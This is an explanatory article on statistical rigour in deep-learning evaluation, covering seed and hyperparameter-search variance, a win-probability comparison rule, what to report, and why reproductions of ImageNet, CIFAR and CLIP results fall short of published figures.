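A comparison between two methods should also account for chance variation in each method's hyperparameter search. Ideally, researchers would repeat the whole search for every measurement. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues estimated that 100 such measurements would take 1,070 hours on their tasks, while one search followed by 100 retrainings would take 21 hours.

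The cheap version has a weakness that more runs cannot cure. Retrained runs share the settings from one search, and perhaps a data split or a seed, so their scores are correlated. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the average correlation between runs, the mean of k runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV

As the number of runs k grows, the variance of their average approaches ρV, not zero, where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With ρ = 0.5, the average of a thousand runs is no more precise than the average of two independent ones. In the experiments, averaging runs that differed only in their initial weights was never more precise than averaging about two full repeats of the search. Varying everything except the search (data split, data order, augmentation, initial weights and dropout) matched the precision of between 2 and 100 full repeats,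 depending on the task, without extra computation.

On a public benchmark, redrawing the test images makes the score hard to compare with published ones. A reasonable compromise is to keep the official test set, vary every training seed and, if compute allows, repeat the hyperparameter search two or three times.

To decide whether method A beats method B, Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that A scores higher in a single pair of runs. The procedure is to train n pairs, count the share that A wins, and compute a 95% interval by resampling the pairs. They accept A as better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. To keep both false alarms and misses at 5%,

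n = ((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 · (0.75 − 0.5)))² ≈ 29

With 29 pairs, a setting needs at least 20 wins to pass. If runs are independent and their noise is normal, a 0.75 probability of winning corresponds to a true lead of 0.95σ, or 0.11 points for the ImageNet ResNet-18.

In the simulations, comparing one run of each method raised a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Comparing averages of 50 runs and requiring a lead of 2σ (the size of a typical published improvement) seldom raised false alarms but missed about 90% of real improvements. The proposed rule raised false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements.

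The rule measures improvement relative to noise, so a noisier method has to gain more points to pass. Whether 0.11 points matters depends on the use. Counting wins also ignores the size of each win, so it is best to report the mean difference and its interval as well. With many competing methods, some will pass by chance, so the threshold should rise with the number of methods.

### What to report

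The final accuracy to report is the mean over the new runs on the untouched images. The standard deviation and the number of runs should appear next to it. An unlabeled "±" is ambiguous, because with σ = 0.12 and five runs, the number after it could be 0.12 (the standard deviation) or 0.05 (the standard error of the mean). Readers also need the search ranges, the number of trials for each method, the rule for choosing the setting and the images used to choose it.

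With invented numbers, a report could read "The classifier reached 94.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set (standard deviation 0.14 over ten new seeds), with settings chosen by running 48 random trials scored on 5,000 held-out training images, then retraining five finalists with five seeds each." A single sentence like this lets a reader work out how much selection could have contributed to the reported accuracy.

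Some people put the validation images back into the training set for the final runs, which usually helps when data are scarce. Google considers this appropriate only if no further tuning will follow, because it leaves no validation images to tune on. Anyone reporting the accuracy should mention this step, because others who repeat the recipe without those images will get a slightly lower score.

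## Reproducing a published result

People who follow a published recipe often get lower accuracy than the paper reports. Part of the shortfall may come from chance, and part from how the original researchers chose which run to report. Estimating both effects first may avoid days of searching for a mistake.

### How much of a gap chance can explain

Suppose a paper gives 95.6% from a single run, and five runs of the same recipe average 95.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The mean of the five has a standard error of 0.2/√5 = 0.09 points, which seems to put the published figure more than five standard errors away. But the published run has noise of its own. The difference between one run and the mean of n others has a standard deviation of

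σ√(1 + 1/n)

which is 0.2 × √1.2 = 0.22 points here, so the gap is 2.3 standard errors.

If σ were known exactly, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2 times in 100. Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and allowing for that with Student's t-distribution raises the probability to about 8 in 100. The gap is suggestive but could still be luck. Twenty runs with the same mean and spread would lower the probability to 2 or 3 in 100. Further runs would help little, because the noise in the one published run would still keep the gap below 2.5 standard errors.

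The published figure may also be the best of several runs. The best of five runs is on average 1.16σ above the mean, which would account for 0.23 points, nearly half the gap. The remaining 0.27 points are about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a mistake.

Readers can seldom tell whether this kind of selection took place. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines model cards, the pages that describe models shared on Hugging Face. In the larger of its two samples, 73% of the cards included evaluation scores, but only three (1.5%) included results for more than one training run.

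### Testing the evaluation before the training

If a paper's trained weights are available, the quickest check is to score them with one's own evaluation code. If the score matches the published one, any gap that remains after retraining the model comes from training. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) recommends this check after a reproduction of a model that predicts how a simulated environment changes. In that reproduction, two details that were missing from the released configuration files, one of them the normalisation of the inputs, determined every result.

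*Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the results of an image classifier called TRUNK. The researchers confirmed the results using the released weights, but had trouble when they retrained the network with the original scripts. Retraining gave 98.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 96.8% for the released weights. On handwritten characters it gave 63.6%, compared with 85.8%, a gap too large for seed noise to explain. They could not train the network at all on CIFAR-10.

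### What to check, in order

The most detailed measurements of individual recipe changes come from older work with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tong He and colleagues, 2018) added training refinements one at a time. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) and *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (PyTorch's developers, 2021) searched for the best recipe for an unchanged network. The standard deviation between runs on ImageNet is about 0.1 points, so effects of 0.1 or 0.2 points in these experiments could be noise.

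1. Batch size and learning rate, as a pair. Code often lists the batch size per GPU, while the learning rate suits the total. PyTorch's recipe uses batches of 128 on each of eight GPUs with a learning rate of 0.5. On a single GPU, the linear scaling rule would reduce that rate to about 0.06. He and colleagues found that going from a batch of 256 to 1,024 with a scaled learning rate lowered accuracy from 75.87% to 75.17%, and that adding warm-up brought it back to 75.93%. In Wightman and colleagues' recipe, a learning rate 2.5 times too small lost 1.6 points.

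2. Schedule and epochs. Lengthening training to 600 epochs gave PyTorch's developers 1.8 points, their largest single gain. They warn that this overstates the effect of length alone, because the stronger augmentation they had already added made long training more useful. A larger batch, warm-up and a cosine schedule together added 0.36 points. It is worth comparing steps as well as epochs, since 600 epochs with batches of 2,048 make 375,000 steps, fewer than the 450,000 in 90 epochs with batches of 256.

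3. Weight decay, including which layers get it. PyTorch's developers gained 0.53 points by cutting λ from 0.0001 to 0.00002 and exempting the normalisation layers. Most of that probably came from the smaller λ, because exempting biases and normalisation parameters alone lost He and colleagues 0.03 points at a batch of 256 and 0.34 at 1,024. With AdamW, λ may also need converting between the two versions in use: at η = 0.001, 0.05 in PyTorch corresponds to 0.00005 in the original.

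4. Augmentation and test resolution. Four augmentation methods and label smoothing each added between 0.12 and 0.32 points to PyTorch's recipe, and 1.2 points together. Before testing, the code shrinks each image and cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking to 232 pixels instead of 256 gained another 0.22 points with the same trained weights.

5. Last or best checkpoint. Wightman and colleagues used the weights from the last epoch. PyTorch's developers took the saved copy with the highest validation accuracy and reported the best of three runs, which alone adds about 0.08 points on average at σ = 0.1. The released weights may also be a running average over the course of training, which added 0.25 points to PyTorch's recipe.

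6. The images used for tuning and scoring. Tuning on the test images added 0.08 to 0.18 points in the CIFAR-10 searches described earlier. The word "test" in a paper is no guarantee of untouched images. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three well-known transformer recipes, labels the ImageNet validation images as the test set. Some papers also score on other images altogether. Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50 averaged 79.72% on the usual validation images and 67.99% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images.

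7. Software versions and the network's exact definition. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed He and colleagues' accuracy by −0.01 and +0.18 points, which is no more than noise. Differences hidden behind a shared name can matter more. The original ResNet-50 halves the image size in some blocks with a filter that skips three quarters of the positions. PyTorch's ResNet-50 halves it one layer later and skips nothing, a change that gained He and colleagues 0.45 points.

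The checks on test resolution, saved copies and scored images need no retraining, so they can run while new training runs are in progress.

Batch normalisation can make the choice of checkpoint misleading, because the layer keeps running statistics during training and uses them at test time. In the reproduction of the environment model, the checkpoint with the best validation loss was simply the one whose statistics were best calibrated. Running a few hundred batches in training mode, without updating the weights, repairs the statistics.

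Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, explained why test resolution matters. Standard augmentation cuts out a random part of each training image, between 8% and 100% of its area, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. At test time the network sees most of the image, so objects look smaller, on average about 0.80 times their size in training. Enlarging the test images by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25, to about 280 pixels per side, should make the sizes match.

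| Test resolution (pixels) | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the same ResNet-50 weights | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaked at 288 pixels, close to the prediction. PyTorch's recipe gets the same effect by training at 176 pixels and testing at 224, a ratio of 1.27.

### One network under many recipes

The effects in the list add up. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 under training recipes from 2015 to 2021. None of the recipes used extra training images, and all the models were tested at 224 pixels. Most of the figures come from Wightman and colleagues' comparison.

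| Recipe | Epochs | Training resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet paper (2015) | 90 | 224 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch's first weights | 90 | 224 | 76.1% |
| DeiT's recipe, designed for transformers | 300 | 224 | 78.4% |
| Wightman and colleagues, short | 100 | 160 | 78.1% |
| Wightman and colleagues, medium | 300 | 224 | 79.8% |
| Wightman and colleagues, long | 600 | 224 | 80.4% |
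| PyTorch's second weights (2021) | 600 | 176 | 80.9% |

The change in where the network halves the image probably explains about half a point of the difference between the first row and the others. The two PyTorch rows use the same network, and the training recipe alone changed its accuracy by 4.7 points, about 47 times the run-to-run noise.

Wightman and colleagues replaced SGD with LAMB, a relative of Adam suited to large batches. They also mixed pairs of training images and used a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction. With the other settings unchanged, accuracy was 79.85% with this loss and 79.18% with the usual cross-entropy. Stronger weight decay raised the cross-entropy result to 79.31%, so part of the new loss's advantage came from settings that suited it.

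Wightman and colleagues also trained the medium recipe with 100 new seeds. Accuracy averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, a minimum of 79.50% and a maximum of 79.98%. The maximum is almost exactly what you would expect from 100 draws from a normal distribution. The published weights came from seed 0, which scored 79.85%, or 0.13 points above the average. They had used seed 0 in their tuning experiments, so the recipe was probably slightly fitted to that seed.

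Variation between seeds affects how to read the recipe's ablations, the experiments that remove or change one ingredient at a time. In one set of four, accuracy fell by 0.23 to 0.28 points relative to seed 0's score, but by only 0.10 to 0.15 relative to the average over seeds. About half of each ingredient's apparent benefit may be the luck of one seed. The best seed on the validation images was not the best on ImageNet-V2, so the luck did not carry over to other images.

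Later recipes have helped smaller networks more. In Hugging Face's *Trick or ResNet Treat*, ResNet-34 reached 77.4% accuracy with a recipe whose label suggests 3,600 epochs of training, compared with 73.3% for PyTorch's first weights and 76.4% for Wightman and colleagues' long recipe. On a slightly modified ResNet-50, the same kind of recipe beat Wightman and colleagues' long recipe by only 0.3 points.

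The ranking of training recipes can depend on the test resolution. At 224 pixels, PyTorch's second set of weights reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the weights from Wightman and colleagues' long recipe. At 288 pixels, PyTorch's weights stayed at 80.9% while the others rose to 81.2%, because PyTorch's recipe had already achieved most of the gain that larger test images give.

Newer papers do not always start from these stronger recipes. Even with Muon, the ResNet-50 in the 2026 survey of 23 optimisers did no better than the 78.1% that Wightman and colleagues' short recipe reached in 100 epochs in 2021.

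### Comparisons with under-tuned baselines

A new method can appear better than its baseline because the baseline used an old training recipe. *Stimulative Training++* (2023) notes that papers use different baseline accuracies for the same ResNet-50, which makes them hard to compare fairly. SE-ResNet-50, which adds small modules that reweight the network's channels, shows how much the baseline can matter. He and colleagues' 2018 comparison lists it at 76.7%, against 75.3% for the original ResNet-50. Under Wightman and colleagues' long recipe, it scored 80.0%, against 80.4% for the plain network, and under their medium recipe it led by 0.3 points. Those recipes suited the plain network, so SE-ResNet-50 may now be under-tuned instead.

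A comparison between two networks can be unfair even when both are trained with the same recipe. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, and trained each network with both recipes.

| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

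ResNet-50 does better than DeiT-S when both use the first recipe, but worse when both use the second. When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points.

Better tuning can also help some methods more than others. *The Price of Locality* (2026) compares backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through a whole network, with three methods that train each layer separately. A recipe with more augmentation and regularisation raised accuracy by 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on Tiny-ImageNet, averaged over the four methods. Backpropagation gained least on CIFAR-100 and most on Tiny-ImageNet, where the new recipe also used larger images. Each result came from a single seed, so the ranking of the three layer-by-layer methods is uncertain.

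Accuracies stored in a public collection of models can be poor baselines even when they come from the right network and dataset. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) retrained the baselines for 19 of 25 CIFAR-100 test cases instead of using the stored values. In the four cases that its method had selected, the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low, and an apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 after retraining. In the 13 unselected cases, the stored accuracies were only 1.4 points too low on average.

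Cases with larger apparent gains also had larger errors in the stored baseline, with a rank correlation of 0.75. We should expect this because the gain is the new score minus the baseline. A baseline that is too low inflates the gain, so a search for large gains tends to select such baselines. The experimenters estimate that only about a fifth of a gain over a stored baseline remains after retraining.

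### The person doing the tuning

*Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much tuning skill varies between people. In the study, 31 people had up to two hours to tune SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, on ten classes of ImageNet, with 13,000 training images, 500 validation images and 500 test images. Everyone had the same hardware, random seed and 15 hyperparameters, and could stop runs that looked bad. Anand and colleagues then trained each person's final configuration ten times with different seeds.

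People with more months of experience tended to reach higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.60, and they needed fewer attempts. The final configurations averaged 55.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 26.3 points between people, while 320 random configurations averaged 41.8%. Beginners guessed more and often changed optional settings right away, while most experienced people began with the default values. Everybody who began with the defaults finished above 50%.

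Accuracy differed by as much as 5 points even among the 11 people with more than nine months of experience. Some of this difference may come from the small validation set. At 80% accuracy, the binomial standard error on 500 images is 1.8 points, so people could easily pick the worse of two similar settings. The study also used only one network and one dataset, and months of experience are a crude measure of skill.

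A gap of 5 points is larger than most claimed improvements over a baseline. A comparison is unfair if someone spends months on the new method and only an afternoon on the baseline. Anand and colleagues recommend tuning the baseline with equal effort and publishing the final settings for both.

### Reproducibility in a CLIP model for histopathology

In *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), Afzaal, Su and colleagues studied hyperparameters and reproducibility together using CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by finding the best-matching description. They started from OpenAI's published weights and trained the model further on about a million captioned microscope images of tissue. They then tested it on lung tissue, colon tissue and lymph nodes, without training it on the labels.

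At first, Afzaal and colleagues could not get the same result twice from identical settings. Fixing every seed and forcing cuDNN to use deterministic routines solved the problem. They then trained 23 configurations, all with seed 0. Accuracy ranged from 34.9% to 78.0% on lung tissue, from 59.1% to 91.1% on colon tissue and from 46.8% to 61.8% on lymph nodes, where guessing would give about 50%.

The paper concludes that random crops with a minimum size of 0.7 or 0.8 work best and that learning rates below 0.00005 lower accuracy on all three datasets. The eight runs that differed only in learning rate and number of epochs show that one run per configuration is weak evidence for such rules.

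| Learning rate | Lung, 50 epochs | Lung, 40 epochs | Colon, 50 epochs | Colon, 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 76.1% | 69.9% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| 0.0001 | 59.5% | 78.0% | 73.0% | 89.8% |
| 0.00005 | 68.9% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| 0.00001 | 58.7% | 59.2% | 69.6% | 74.0% |

Training for 10 fewer epochs changed lung accuracy by −6, +18, −21 and +1 points at four learning rates, ordered from highest to lowest. No plausible effect of training length would vary this way, so the noise between runs is probably many points. The highest learning rate still looks better than the lowest. But the rule about learning rates below 0.00005 fails on lymph nodes, where 0.00001 scored 56.7% and 57.5% and 0.00005 scored 50.3% and 49.9%. Repeating one configuration with five seeds would have shown which differences in the tables are large enough to interpret.

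### What recent reproductions recovered

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) first reproduced a published classifier for chest X-rays. Over three seeds, a 121-layer convolutional network had a mean score of 0.7983 (out of 1), with a spread of 0.0009. Two earlier papers had reported 0.805 and 0.807. The gaps were within the paper's chosen tolerance of 0.01, but they were seven to ten times the spread between seeds, so they probably came from differences in training recipe or test protocol.

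They also repeated a published experiment that added augmentation in five steps. They reproduced its main result, that all the gain comes from the first two steps. Every score was 0.0016 to 0.0094 lower than the published one, and the top three steps came out in a different order. The published differences between those three steps were smaller than the seed noise, which could not be measured from the original single runs.

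Bigger problems can appear when the code differs from the paper. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) examined a method that trains CLIP to detect glaucoma in eye scans while treating demographic groups more equally. The official code computed the fairness term differently from the published formula and chose the final model on the test images. Bakker and colleagues corrected the model selection, then ran both the official code and a version that followed the paper, three times each. They found some evidence of the original bias in CLIP. The method narrowed the statistical differences it targeted, but neither version improved accuracy or fairness.

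Talking to the original authors can resolve differences between reproduced and published results. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) covers seven papers on detecting generated images, and the reproduced results disagreed with the published figures for four of them. Discussions with the original authors explained or fixed three of these disagreements, including one in which the reproducers had prepared the images differently. The fourth remained unexplained.

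A larger 2019 replication effort, covering machine learning in general, supports the same conclusion. It reproduced 162 of 255 papers (63.5%) without using the authors' code. According to *Position* (2026), the share rises to 85% when the original authors help.

AI agents now try to reproduce published results too. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, in vision and other fields, each with one result to reproduce and a fixed computing budget. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the paper came with code, data and weights. The best rate fell to 27% when the agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15% when they also had to write the code. Three of the four agents used models with freely downloadable weights, and stronger models would probably reproduce more.

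Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so computing power was rarely the obstacle. The agents' most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. For a classifier, checking the parameter count takes seconds, and checking the baseline accuracy takes one training run. If the baseline is several σ below the paper's, the mistake is in something the baseline and the new method share, such as the data, the schedule or the evaluation code.
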